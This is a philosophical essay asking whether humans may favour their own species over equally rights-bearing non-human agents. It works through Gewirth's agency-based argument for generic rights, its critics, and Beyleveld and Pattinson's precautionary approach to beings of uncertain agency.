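# Species partiality and species-neutral generic rights: may humans prefer their own kind?

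## What does it mean to prefer one's own kind when others have equal rights?

Species partiality means giving extra weight to members of one's own species because they are members of it. Philosophers mostly discuss it in connection with animals, where many people already assume that humans have the stronger claim. Whether it is permissible is a harder question when the other being is an equal. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) argued that every being able to act for its own purposes, whatever its species, has rights to freedom and well-being. If his argument succeeds, a non-human could have exactly the same rights as a human. That would leave open whether humans may still put humans first, and if so, whether they may do it only when a human community could not otherwise survive.

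Suppose a ferry has sunk, and a woman in a rowing boat can reach only one of two survivors in time. One is human. The other belongs to another species, say an intelligent visitor from a distant planet, who makes plans, weighs choices and wants to go on living as much as the human does. Both are strangers to her, and she understands them equally well. They have equally many good years ahead, nobody depends on either of them, and rescuing either would be only a minor inconvenience to her. They have the same claim to life. May she row to the human because he is human?

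The details are meant to exclude other reasons for choosing him. If he were her brother, she would have a reason to save him that didn't extend to other humans. If she could read human distress but not the visitor's, she might sensibly act on the evidence she understood better, but that reason would lapse once she learned to read the visitor. Intuitions about such cases are probably never entirely free of such reasons, so they deserve some suspicion.

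The case does not depend on an unusual view of what non-humans could be. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) imagines an animal that is self-conscious and autonomous because of a genetic anomaly. He thinks most people would grant it a higher standing than other animals, perhaps one comparable to a human person's.

### The terms

An agent is a being that acts voluntarily for purposes it has chosen. It can have any kind of body or ancestry. It does not even need free will, since Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, requires only that it feel itself to be the cause of what it does. Generic rights are rights to the things any agent needs in order to act at all, or to act successfully, whatever its purposes. A person, in the moral sense used here, is a being that holds those rights in full, and a human person is one who also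 belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*. The visitor in the water is a person but not a human. Whether a newborn baby is a person in this sense is disputed.

A being has moral status when others owe it something for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* adds that such a being can be wronged. If dogs have moral status, someone who kicks a dog for fun wrongs the dog, whereas someone who smashes a neighbour's vase wrongs only the neighbour. Clarke and Savulescu (2021) conclude in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* that any justification for harming a being with moral status must take that harm into account. Many philosophers also speak of full moral status, the highest degree, which brings a very strong presumption against killing or experimenting on the being. Some add that it also brings strong reasons to help the being and treat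 it fairly.

Partiality means giving someone extra weight because of a relation to them, as parents do with their children, without implying that they rank higher than others. Speciesism means treating species membership as a moral reason in itself. Most writers who use the word mean it as an accusation, modelled on "racism", although Bernard Williams openly defended the human preference. Speciesism is broader than anthropocentrism because, as the philosopher Oscar Horta points out, people also discriminate among animals, treating large or pretty ones better than the rest. Under the neutral definition, the woman who rows to the human because he is human acts as a speciesist, but the definition doesn't settle whether she does anything wrong.

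### Higher status and favour among equals

Someone who thinks she should save the human may believe that humans have a higher moral status than the visitor. Or she may believe that the two are equals but that a human may still favour a human. Only the second belief is species partiality, but people often conflate the two. Engel, in *Bernstein on Moral Status and the Comparative Value of Lives*, discusses a "human superiority thesis" that combines the claim that human interests deserve preference over the like interests of animals with the claim that human lives are worth more. The phrase fairly describes a common outlook, but the preference could be defensible even if human lives are not worth more.

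One can also, evidently, assign rights by species and still resist a general preference for one's own. *Escaping Species Hierarchy*, a 2025 piece on the IACL-AIDC Blog, makes a claim about status. It attributes the equal status of all humans to the fact that they belong to one species, and holds that equality is not the right principle for other forms of life. *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, an article from the same year, also bases rights on species membership but disclaims a "human-first mindset", while allowing that human rights could take priority for a time.

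According to McMahan, a being's moral status gives reasons to everyone who can act on reasons, including Martians, whereas a special relation gives reasons only to those who stand in it. He applies this contrast to humans with severe cognitive impairments, but it also applies to a rescuer in a boat who can save either a human or a visitor of her own species. If humans had higher moral status, she would have to save the human. If humans' preference for their own kind is only partiality, she may save the visitor, just as a human rescuer may save the human. Anyone who defends species partiality therefore has to accept that other species may be partial against humans on the same terms.

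Strong convictions about whom to save do not settle the question of moral status either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it may be worse for a father to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's, yet nobody concludes that the two children differ in moral status. Nor does saving an adult human before a rabbit show a difference in status. If the human loses much more by dying than the rabbit does, that explains the choice even if the two have equal status. In the ferry case the losses are equal, so they cannot explain the choice, but a relation, like a father's to his child, might still explain it without a difference in status.

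According to Sandler and Basl (2021), many ethicists adopt a species-based view of moral status because they believe that only a difference in status could justify the different treatment of humans and animals that most people accept. If partiality among equals could justify some of that treatment by itself, these ethicists would have less reason to rank humans above animals. How much it could justify depends on what humans and animals would have equal rights to.

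### What the rights protect

Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must claim rights to freedom and well-being, and then grant them to all other agents, or contradict themselves. His Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) therefore requires agents to act in accord with the generic rights of those they affect as well as their own. Beyleveld, who has defended the argument for decades, concedes that it has met widespread scepticism. White reports in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* that it attracted a great deal of attention until about 2000 and very little afterwards. Work in the tradition continues, most recently in *Rights-Based Ethics* (2026), a collection co-edited by Marcus Düwell.

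In this theory, freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. Violence, coercion, deception and addiction can take it away. Well-being has three levels, described in Per Bauhn's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*. Basic well-being covers the preconditions of action: life, health, physical integrity and mental balance, together with the food, clothing and shelter that sustain them. Nonsubtractive well-being covers whatever keeps an agent's existing powers of action from shrinking. Theft, a broken promise or malicious slander reduces these powers, though the victim can still act. Additive well-being covers what increases an agent's powers, such as education, income, self-esteem and courage.

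The levels also form a ranking. When rights conflict, the right to what an agent needs more for successful action takes priority, so a bystander must save a drowning child even if doing so ruins her clothes.

Beyleveld writes that basic goods such as food and shelter are necessary means "for human agents". The right itself is to whatever an agent needs in order to act, and another species might need other things. An alien that breathed methane, for example, would presumably have a basic right to methane.

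There can be two kinds of right to each of these goods. A negative right is a right that others not interfere, so the visitor has a right that nobody push it off the ferry. A positive right is a right to be helped. *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* (Bauhn, 2011) quotes at length Gewirth's example of this second kind. Carr, an excellent swimmer, is lying on a deserted beach beside a motorboat with a long rope attached. He sees Davis struggling in deep water and hears him shout. Carr could throw the rope but can't be bothered, and Davis drowns. Carr has not attacked anyone, but on Gewirth's view he has failed in a duty to Davis, since Davis could not save himself and Carr could have saved him at "no comparable cost".

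A comparable cost is a loss to the helper about as serious as the loss the help would prevent. Bauhn thinks that requiring rescuers to make every sacrifice short of their own lives would be too demanding. In his reading, nobody has to accept the total and permanent loss of a basic capacity, such as sight or the use of the limbs, for a stranger's sake, but an opera singer must risk a cold that keeps her off the stage for a while. People with special responsibilities may owe more, and a bodyguard, for example, may have to risk her life.

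Positive rights are the more controversial half of the theory. The libertarian Jan Narveson, among others, argued that Gewirth had not established them. Even their defenders often begin with simpler situations than the one at the ferry. Alm (2022), in *Positive Rights*, considers only cases with one person in danger and one who can help. At the ferry, two are in danger, but a duty to assist extends only as far as the rescuer's ability, so she does not fail in it merely by leaving one of them behind. She still has to choose. On Bauhn's account, she should first look for special relationships and then, if there are none, save the larger number. Here the choice is between one and one, so numbers cannot settle it. His examples of people with a special duty to a drowning child are the parents, the lifeguard and whoever pushed the child in. It is not obvious whether being of the same species also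 creates a special duty.

Species partiality is therefore hard to justify in a theory built on agency. A theory that begins from membership in the human species can give humans priority in how it distributes rights, and one that grades status by mental capacity might still rank humans highest. Gewirth's theory can do neither, because it bases rights on agency alone and the visitor is an agent. A strict libertarian would also have an easy answer to the ferry case, because if nobody has a right to be rescued, the woman in the boat may follow her preferences. In Gewirth's theory, the visitor has as strong a claim to her help as the human does, and she needs a reason that the theory can accept if she disregards it.

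### How strong a preference?

"May humans prefer humans?" is too vague to answer, because a preference can range from a slight feeling to a refusal to recognise any rights but one's own. The scale below is only a way to distinguish five strengths of preference, and none of the philosophers cited here uses it. In the scale, "outsider" means a non-human person.

1. Warmer concern: a rescuer treats both survivors alike but grieves more for the human when she reaches neither in time.
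2. Breaking ties: with two equal claims and time to reach only one survivor, she rows to the human.
3. Aid against greater need: a doctor gives the last dose of a drug to a human who would otherwise be ill for a month, and an outsider dies for want of it.
4. Infringing rights: a town seizes the medicine that an outsider needs to stay alive and gives it to human patients.
5. Denying rights: a court dismisses an outsider's complaint of assault on the ground that only humans can be wronged.

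An argument that justifies one of these forms of preference may not justify another. Warmer concern for one's own kind hardly needs a justification, since generic rights govern conduct and nobody has a right to equal grief. But such feelings do tend to affect conduct.

Breaking ties in favor of humans looks almost as innocent, and perhaps it is. But the woman could have tossed a coin, which would have given the visitor an even chance of living. Her policy of rowing to the human leaves the visitor no chance, and if nearly all the boats in the region belong to humans with the same policy, outsiders will lose nearly every tie. Those who think full moral status includes fair treatment would count this against her, unless the relation between two humans can excuse an unequal distribution. They accept that some relationships can, so the objection is not decisive.

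Helping one's own kind when an outsider's need is greater is much harder to defend in Gewirth's terms. The doctor lets an outsider die to spare a human a limited and temporary loss, but ranking goods by how necessary they are for action puts the outsider's life first. The town, by contrast, takes a basic good that the outsider already has, which violates a negative right. The town's motive is partiality, but partiality does not ordinarily justify theft, especially when it kills the victim.

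The court's ruling rests on an extreme claim about status, not on partiality, because it denies that the outsider is an equal whom anyone could treat unequally. To defend it against Gewirth, a human would have to show that the outsider is not an agent, or that the argument from agency to rights fails at some step before it extends to other species.

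## Why would rights based on agency reach beyond the human species?

Gewirth's argument starts from the fact that someone acts to achieve a purpose, which assumes less than a claim about human nature would. The woman in the rowing boat acts for a purpose, and so does the visitor when it swims towards her. Anyone who wants to limit the rights to humans must therefore reject a later step, and critics have concentrated on two. They doubt that needing something commits anyone to claiming a right to it, and that claiming a right for oneself commits anyone to granting it to others.

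### From a purpose to a right

The argument is written in the first person, and Gewirth thinks anyone who can act can go through it on their own behalf. The version below follows Bauhn's summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and takes the duty to help from Beyleveld's. The speaker is the woman in the boat.

1. I am rowing in order to reach a survivor. I do this voluntarily, for a purpose I have chosen.
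2. My purpose is good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I cannot expect to achieve this purpose, or any other, without freedom and well-being. They are therefore necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other agents ought not to take them from me, and ought to help me keep them when they can and I cannot manage alone.
6. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
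7. I have these rights because I am an agent.
8. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Step 2 does not require her to think her purpose is morally right or good for her. A burglar thinks his burglary worth doing, and a glutton may think the same of a dinner he knows will harm him. Someone can even value a purpose in this sense while believing they ought not to pursue it.

Step 3 covers only what pursuing any purpose requires. Climbing a mountain, writing a dissertation and growing tomatoes take different skills, but they all require being alive, lucid and free to move.

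Step 4 relies on the ordinary rule that anyone who wants an end must take the necessary means or give up the end. Since every end requires some freedom and well-being, the rower cannot escape the rule by changing her plans. She may still decide to risk her life, or even to end it. Beyleveld therefore adds that she ought to defend her freedom and well-being unless she is willing to accept damage to her ability to act. For the same reason, she can waive the right in step 6, so others owe her restraint and help only to the extent that she wants it.

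Up to step 6, the agent claims the rights only because she herself needs what they protect, and Gewirth calls such a claim prudential. Step 8 is a moral claim because it concerns the interests of all agents, including those who are not acting now but will later. The Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) follows directly from step 8.

Gewirth claims that every agent must accept that all agents have rights, though he does not claim to prove outright that they do. He calls such a judgement "dialectically necessary". It is dialectical because the argument starts from what an agent accepts from her own point of view, and necessary because she must accept it simply to understand herself as an agent, whatever else she believes. An argument that started from her faith or her love of humanity might also persuade her, but it would be dialectically contingent, since another agent could lack that faith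 or love.

Gewirth also uses this method to avoid violating Hume's Law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He derives the rower's rights from her own value judgement, in step 2, that her purpose is worth pursuing, not from the bare fact that she acts. Every later step works out what that judgement commits her to.

But a judgement can be unavoidable and still false. Someone who is deliberating can hardly help thinking that her choice is open, for example, but that does not refute determinism. Gewirth replies, and Bauhn agrees, that what a rational agent ought to do is the same as what she is rationally justified in thinking she ought to do. This reply seems good enough here, because the rower wants to know how she may treat the visitor, and she cannot coherently treat it as having no rights if she cannot coherently deny that it has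 them.

### "Because I am human"

Whether the rights extend beyond humans depends on step 7. Suppose the rower accepts everything up to step 6 and then says, "I have these rights because I am human." She could grant the same rights to every other human and none to the visitor, and still seem consistent.

Gewirth answers with what he calls the argument from the sufficiency of agency. It aims to show that she must regard being an agent as enough, by itself, for having the rights. Applied to species, it goes like this:

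1. I cannot deny that I have the generic rights without contradicting that I am an agent. (This is the result of steps 1 to 6.)
2. Suppose that I have the rights only because I am human.
3. Then, if I were an agent but not human, I would not have them.
4. But if I were an agent but not human, I would still act for purposes and still need freedom and well-being. By line 1, I would still have to hold that I had the rights.
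5. So line 2 commits me to denying that I have the rights in a case where, as an agent, I cannot deny it.
6. I must therefore give up line 2 and accept that being an agent is enough.
7. The visitor is an agent.
8. I must therefore accept that the visitor has the rights.

In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld*, Beyleveld states the inference for any property that an agent does not necessarily have. His examples in the earlier article include sex, name, height, nationality, creed and eye colour. He does not list species, but it belongs with them because acting for a purpose does not require being human.

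Most rights do not work this way. A Norwegian may claim a right to enter Norway because she is Norwegian, and she can admit without contradiction that she would have no such right if she were Brazilian. The rower cannot make a similar admission about her generic rights, because she would have to claim them under any description that left her an agent. The argument therefore depends on line 1 being a claim that she *must* make. If she merely happened to believe that she had the rights, she could attach any condition to them.

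Line 3 also rules out the compromise that she has the rights because she is a human agent, with both properties needed. On that view, she would still lose the rights if she stopped being human but remained an agent. She can consistently hold that being human gives her rights too, but that does not exclude the visitor.

The argument depends on whether being an agent involves being human, and it doesn't, even if being this particular rower does. Many people think that nobody could have belonged to another species, since a being with different ancestry would have been somebody else. On that view, line 3 asks the rower to imagine something impossible, but the argument does not really need it to be possible. Her name and her parents are equally inseparable from her on some views, and it would be odd to conclude that she could base her right not to be killed on either of them.

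The inference is hard to fault once line 1 is accepted, but every weakness of the first six steps carries over to line 1. Lines 4 and 8 also may not concern the same thing, because what the rower would have to claim if she were an alien may differ from what she has to grant to someone else who is an alien.

### From needing to claiming

The rower needs freedom and well-being. Why must she think that anyone else ought to leave them alone?

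Bauhn, following Gewirth, argues that an agent must claim a right to the goods she regards as indispensable. If she denied having this right, she would have to find it acceptable to be left without them. She would then hold both that she must have these goods and that she need not.

The trouble is that "unacceptable" has two senses. A chess player who cannot win without her queen finds losing it unacceptable in the sense that she does everything she can to prevent it. But she does not think her opponent ought to leave the queen on the board, and she has no complaint when he takes it. The rower might regard threats to her life in the same way, as things to resist rather than wrongs to protest. Kai Nielsen accused Gewirth of this sort of slide from a "must" that expresses need to an "ought" that binds other people.

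Unlike a chess player, who has agreed to the rules and can carry on after losing, the rower has agreed to nothing, and losing her life would end everything else she pursues. This makes her resistance more urgent, but urgency alone doesn't place a duty on the person she is resisting.

Beyleveld has offered several arguments that an agent must claim a right against interference. One starts from the agent's duty to defend the conditions of her own agency. She can carry out this duty only if she has those conditions, and she will not have them if others interfere, so she must hold that others ought not to interfere. Another appeals to consistency of attitude. Gewirth had argued that an agent must oppose interference, and Beyleveld adds that, of everything she accepts about interference, only the judgement that she has a right against it requires this opposition. Neither argument fully answers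 the chess player example, because a chess player also opposes what her opponent is trying to do, yet her aim of winning does not impose a duty on him.

The most ingenious attempt is in Beyleveld's article on human rights. Beyleveld supposes that the rower is completely impartial, so that another agent's need for freedom and well-being counts for as much as her own in deciding what she may do. She already thinks she ought to defend her own freedom and well-being, subject to her own wishes. Being impartial, she must also think she ought to defend the other agent's, subject to *his* wishes, and that is what it means for him to have the generic rights. Since she has only extended to him the attitude she had to herself, that attitude must have been a rights-claim from the start. Beyleveld believes that this refutes all scepticism about the step.

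The rower's impartiality probably doesn't establish step 5. She concludes that *she* has duties to the other agent, so he has rights against her. When she takes the same attitude towards herself, she finds duties that she has concerning her own freedom and well-being. But step 5 requires that *he* have a duty towards her, and her attitude doesn't supply one unless her oughts already bind other people, which was the original question.

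### From my reasons to yours

Even if the rower must claim rights for herself, many critics would deny that she can reach step 8. They read her reasons as agent-relative, meaning that they are reasons for her but not, as such, for anyone else. When two people run for the last seat on a train, each must admit that the other has an equally good reason to run, but neither has to slow down. On this reading, the rower can universalise her claim by accepting that every agent, including the visitor, has just as good a reason to demand freedom and well-being for itself, without owing the visitor anything.

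Adina Schwartz raised this objection in her 1979 review of *Reason and Morality*, arguing that an agent must concede that others have sound prudential reasons to claim rights but may still rationally refuse to grant them. Bernard Williams later gave the most influential version of this general criticism. The critics argue that if the rower's own need justifies her claim, she could be committed to the visitor's rights only if she needed the visitor to have freedom and well-being, which she usually doesn't.

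Gewirth replies that the agent has said she has a right *because* she is an agent, which is more than citing a need. It is a general principle of reasoning that if a quality is sufficient for something to be true of one subject, the same thing is true of every subject with that quality. Bauhn relies on this principle when he moves from the single agent's claim to the rights of all. The critic will answer that she claimed a right only from her own point of view, so the principle shows only that each agent has a right from its own point of view.

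Beyleveld thinks that this misidentifies the ground of the claim, and he partly blames Gewirth's word "prudential". The word can mean that the rower's need justifies her claim, or only that nobody has yet shown that she must give another agent's claim the same weight as her own. Her needs determine *what* she claims rights to, namely the conditions of acting. But she must claim rights at all because she could not otherwise understand herself as a being that acts for purposes, and she shares this ground with the visitor. According to Beyleveld, most commentators overlook the argument from the sufficiency of agency because they keep looking for the justification in her needs.

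Two critics challenged him further. One objection, which Beyleveld attributes to James Scheuermann, is that the phrase "I am an agent" is ambiguous. It can mean that the rower belongs to the class of agents, or that she is this particular agent, who cares about her own purposes. According to the objection, she reasons as this particular agent, so she has to support the visitor only if the visitor cares about her purposes too. Beyleveld replies that she could not be this particular agent without being an agent at all, because her choices, desires and beliefs presuppose general capacities that the visitor also has.

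That is true, but it may not be enough, because something can be a condition of having a reason without being the reason. I could not be thirsty if I were not alive, but my reason to drink is my thirst, not my being alive. Beyleveld would say that the rower's understanding of herself as an agent is the reason and not just a condition of it, and much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about whether that is so.

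Andrew Chitty's objection concerns whose will counts. The rower claims that others must protect her freedom and well-being as *she* wishes. Universalising this claim may show only that everyone must have freedom and well-being as far as she wishes, which would make her a dictator rather than an equal. Beyleveld answers that her authority over her own life comes from her being an agent, so the visitor must have the same authority over its life. This answer is persuasive only to someone who already accepts his account of where that authority comes from.

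David Enoch raises a different objection, which applies even if the whole derivation succeeds. He argues that showing what agents must accept does not show what anybody ought to do, unless there is some independent reason to be an agent. Beyleveld considers this challenge incoherent, because anyone who asks why they should care already credits themselves with attitudes that can move them to act, and someone who was not an agent could not ask the question. Even if this reply rules out the question, it may not provide the reason the questioner wanted.

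The derivation's defenders have increasingly presented it as a Kantian argument about what agents must think to see themselves as agents, rather than as an argument from self-interest. This helps against critics who take Gewirth to be trying to derive altruism from egoism. It helps less against those who, like E. J. Bond in 1980, accept much of the reasoning but deny that prudential claims become moral ones when everybody has to make them. Gewirth replied to Bond that the claims never depended on a hidden moral principle. One can agree with him on this point and still hold that morality is something else, such as a body of facts that people grasp by intuition.

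None of these objections supports restricting rights to humans. If needing something does not commit the rower to claiming a right, it does not commit her to claiming a right of any kind, including one limited to humans. If her need is a reason only for her, then neither the man in the water nor the visitor has a reason to respect it, and she is free to ignore both of them. Gewirth's critics have mostly been defending the possibility of the egoist, who does not favour humans as such. To arrive at a morality that includes the man and excludes the visitor, the rower would need a further premise that makes human needs matter to her in a way that alien needs do not, such as Roger Wertheimer's claim that we universalise as humans.

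### What a computer can check

An argument this long could contain a faulty step. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller translated it into a formal language and checked it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows by explicit rules. They needed a logic that could handle obligation, possibility and the word "I" together, since the argument uses all three. They found that the conclusion followed from the premises once these were written out.

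They also had to repair the argument by adding assumptions that the prose version leaves unstated. One, related to the principle that "ought" implies "can", is that if I ought to have something, it ought to be possible for me to have it. This connects the agent's need for something to other people's interference, which could make it impossible for the agent to have it.

A valid proof can have false premises. One premise here leads from what is necessarily good for an agent to what ought to be the case, and a sceptic about step 5 would reject that premise. The formalisation makes it much less likely that Gewirth made an elementary mistake, and it shows which premise opponents can dispute, but it doesn't establish whether an agent's needs give anyone else a duty.

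### Starting from human rights

Beyleveld has a second argument for people who accept roughly the first four steps but doubt the rest. It replaces the disputed steps with a belief many of them already hold, that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights proclaimed in 1948.

Suppose the rower believes this, perhaps simply because she grew up with it. To treat the man in the water as her equal, she must be impartial in the way already described, so she must grant him the generic rights.

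She might object that the Declaration lists other rights but not these. Beyleveld answers that it is insincere to grant somebody a right to do something while denying them a right to the means of doing it. Nobody can speak, worship or marry without the general conditions of acting, so if she believes humans have any rights to act, she must also grant them rights to those conditions. He therefore concludes that anyone who interprets human rights law must do so consistently with the PGC.

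The argument is dialectically contingent, since it gives someone who rejects human equality no reason to accept its conclusion. Beyleveld reports that Gewirth avoided such arguments for this reason. But a great many people and nearly all governments profess to accept human equality, so this limitation may not seem serious.

The difference is very large for a visitor who is an agent but not human. Beyleveld points out that the PGC demands impartiality between agents, whereas the Declaration demands it between humans, and he defines human rights as rights that people hold simply by virtue of being human. Someone who starts from human rights in this sense can follow the argument to its end and grant generic rights only to human agents without contradicting herself, because her first premise is limited to humans and she never said that agents were equal.

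The premise that all humans are equal might extend beyond humans, depending on why they are equal. The first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights describes them as endowed with reason and conscience. If that explains their equality, the visitor also qualifies if it has both. But a believer in human rights need not accept this explanation, and she has a motive to resist it because it raises awkward questions about humans who are only partly or only possibly agents. She can instead treat human equality as basic, or base it on membership of the species.

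The other possibility is to use the human rights argument to support the original one. Beyleveld does this too, in his reasoning about the impartial rower. If that reasoning worked, the rower would have to claim the generic rights simply as an agent. The argument from the sufficiency of agency would then apply, and she could no longer make those rights conditional on species. But this depends on the weakest part of Beyleveld's case. The argument from human rights therefore seems either fairly secure and limited to humans, or open to all agents and about as controversial as Gewirth's own derivation.

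Beyleveld argues that anyone who believes in equal concern and respect for all *agents* must accept the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), even if the step from one agent's rights to everyone's fails. This argument would extend rights to a non-human visitor who is an agent. But it would not persuade a human who wanted to exclude the visitor, because she would reject equal concern for all agents for the same reason.

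Still, anyone who cites human rights law to exclude the visitor reads too much into it. Beyleveld, discussing whether animals could have rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, treats the question as one of jurisdiction. The PGC can require respect for a being's interests without requiring one legal document to cover every being that has them. A treaty about humans may leave out visitors from other planets merely because its drafters did not expect any.

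## Which beings hold generic rights, and do humans hold more of them?

The visitor at the ferry is an easy case because it clearly acts for its own purposes. Hens, trout and newborn babies do not clearly do so. If only agents hold generic rights and hens are not agents, a rescuer can justify saving a man before a hen without appealing to any preference for her own species. A theory can therefore rank most humans above most animals without mentioning species, because most humans are agents and most animals probably are not.

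All agents hold the same generic rights. Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000) point out in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action* that abilities beyond the level agency requires bring no extra rights. A visitor far cleverer than any human would hold the same rights as the man in the water, and so would a human of very modest abilities. Humans hold more of these rights than hens do, but no more than any other agent.

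The theory looks much less attractive for beings below that level. If it reserves rights for agents, it seems to give a newborn no more rights than a hen. Gewirth did not accept this result.

### Rights in proportion

Gewirth's answer in *Reason and Morality* is the principle of proportionality. According to this principle, when having some quality gives beings a right, those with more of the quality, in the respect that matters, have proportionally more of the right. For example, someone who owns a tenth of a company's shares receives a tenth of the dividend.

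Gewirth holds that generic rights are proportional to agency, as dividends are proportional to shares. Young children, people with severe mental disabilities, fetuses and animals all approach agency to some extent, so they hold generic rights to that extent. This would explain a good deal of ordinary opinion. For example, a rescuer could owe more to a dog than to a trout, and more to a toddler than to a dog, without considering their species.

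His treatment of the fetus gives an idea of what a partial right would be. The fetus has no right to freedom, presumably because it cannot make choices, but it has a right to what it needs to develop into an agent, above all its life. This right is minimal compared with the pregnant woman's rights, which override it in any conflict, but it grows stronger as the pregnancy advances.

James Hill, in a 1984 essay that Beyleveld and Pattinson quote, supposed that an agent would accept the principle because doing so is rational and because the principle has been central to traditional ideas of distributive justice. Beyleveld and Pattinson find these grounds too weak. The rower can reject a traditional idea of justice without contradicting her own agency, but Gewirth claims that she does contradict it if she denies the generic rights. Anything he adds to the list of right-holders needs equally strong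 support.

Hill himself doubted that it could have such support. Beyleveld writes in *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus* that Hill held that non-agents can have at most a derivative status, so agents should protect them only for some other agent's sake. Beyleveld thinks Hill was probably right about non-agents as such.

### Part of a qualification

Suppose a medical student must pass ten examinations to get a licence to operate. After passing nine, she is much closer to a licence than someone who has passed none, but she still may not perform any part of an operation. Her right to operate does not increase with each pass in the way a shareholder's dividends increase with each share.

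Gewirth's principle holds only where a being can have some of the right without the full amount of the quality. Beyleveld and Pattinson's main objection is that generic rights, like the licence, don't meet this condition, because only agents can have any of them. They argue this from the derivation, in which the rower claims the rights only as means to her own purposes and can therefore waive them. Someone who could not choose whether to waive such a right could not hold it, and making that choice takes all the abilities of an agent.

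A defender of Gewirth might reply that beings close to agency have protections similar to generic rights, except that they cannot waive them. Beyleveld and Pattinson answer that this changes the kind of protection, whereas the principle only supports conclusions about the amount. Similarly, it might be sensible to let the student assist in the operating theatre, but her nine passes do not entail that permission, and the permission is not nine-tenths of a licence.

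This objection seems sound against anyone who accepts the derivation, because the power to waive follows from the way the agent claims the rights. Babies and dogs might still have claims that rest on something other than agency, such as their capacity to suffer, but a defender of Gewirth who appealed to suffering would be adding a second foundation to the theory.

The principle is also unclear about what counts as approaching agency. Andersson (2016), in *Challenging the principle of proportionality*, distinguishes a physical reading, on which a being approaches agency as it acquires the physical constitution that agency requires, from a mental reading, on which only its actual mental capacities count. Andersson considers the physical reading far more problematic. On the more plausible mental reading, Andersson argues, a fetus's development makes no difference to its rights until at least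 the twentieth week of pregnancy, whereas Gewirth held that its rights grow throughout. Andersson suggests, more cautiously, that the argument extends to later stages too.

Her distinction also affects comparisons between species. A newborn human has the beginnings of a brain that will normally support agency, while an adult chimpanzee will never have a human brain. The newborn might have an advantage if physical constitution counted, but if only present mental capacity counts, the chimpanzee almost certainly does.

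### Treating what acts like an agent as an agent

Beyleveld and Pattinson think Gewirth was right to protect babies and animals but gave the wrong reason. They hold that only agents have generic rights, and ask how anyone can tell which beings are agents. Their argument has seven steps when applied to the rower.

1. She knows directly that she is an agent, because being one is partly a matter of having certain mental attitudes, and she has access to her own.
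2. She has no such access to anyone else's mind. The man shouting in the water could conceivably be an automaton without a mind, and no observation could prove that he isn't.
3. She can make two mistakes about him. If she treats an automaton as an agent, she restricts her own conduct for nothing. If she treats an agent as an automaton, she denies the standing of a being that has rights.
4. Since the PGC is binding without exception, nothing can justify violating it. To run an avoidable risk of violating it is itself a violation.
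5. She must therefore treat anything that behaves like an agent as an agent, and completely disregard the possibility that it is not one.
6. A being that shows only some of the signs might also be an agent. She must protect it too, unless this conflicts with more important duties under the PGC.
7. If she cannot protect two such beings, she should protect the one that is more likely to be an agent.

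Beyleveld and Pattinson compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because wrongly disbelieving would be so much worse than wrongly believing. They conclude that a being's moral status is proportional to the probability that it is an agent. The rower must take that probability to be 1 for a being that behaves fully like an agent, and lower for one that shows fewer signs of agency.

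On this account a being holds the generic rights in full or not at all, and the rower does not know which is true of the dog. She cannot treat it exactly as she treats the man, because it gives no sign that it can waive a right, so she has to protect it as a guardian would. Beyleveld and Pattinson expect their account to give much the same practical results as Gewirth's.

That expectation depends on step 6, which turns a partial resemblance to agents into a partial probability of being one. A calf that shows half the signs of agency might be an agent that something prevents from showing the rest, or it might simply lack the other capacities. Beyleveld and Pattinson say that the more signs a being shows, the less fanciful a story we need to explain the missing ones. This is a good reason to think a chimpanzee is more likely than a trout to be an agent, but it doesn't show that half the signs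 make agency half as likely. The probability that the calf is an agent might be one in a million, and then the duty to protect it would have almost no weight. Beyleveld himself calls the probability that a fetus is an agent very small.

### A calculation and its limits

When duties conflict, Beyleveld proposes comparing the risks to each party, which he calls a needs calculus. The risk to a party depends on how likely it is to be an agent, how badly the harm would damage it if it is an agent, and how likely the harm is to happen. He applies this to an abortion that would save a pregnant woman's life. If one of the two must die and nothing else differs, only the probability of agency matters. The woman's is 1 and the fetus's is lower, so her life comes first, unless she chooses otherwise.

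The numbers in this example are invented. A flood has cut off a woman and a chimpanzee, and a rescuer can reach only one of them in time. Without help, the chimpanzee will certainly drown. What will happen to the woman without help is also certain, but it differs from case to case. The probability of agency is 1 for her and 0.4 for the chimpanzee, and the harm of death is set at 100. Beyleveld does not say how to combine such figures, but multiplying them is the simplest way.

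| What the woman would lose | Risk to the woman | Risk to the chimpanzee | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her life (100) | 1 × 100 = 100 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | The woman |
| Her sight (50) | 1 × 50 = 50 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | The woman |
| A finger (5) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | The chimpanzee |

If both would die, any probability below 1 for the chimpanzee gives the same answer. If the woman would instead lose her sight, the answer depends on the probability. If it is 0.6 rather than 0.4, the risk to the chimpanzee becomes 60, so the rescuer should leave the woman to go blind. Nobody knows how to measure that probability closely enough to choose between 0.4 and 0.6, or how to establish that blindness is half as bad as death.

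Beyleveld acknowledges that once two of the quantities differ, ranking them as more or less is no longer enough, and the calculation requires absolute values on a common scale. He leaves open whether such a scale is possible. Without one, he thinks, only extreme cases are fairly easy, and people with the authority to decide the rest would have to do so in good faith.

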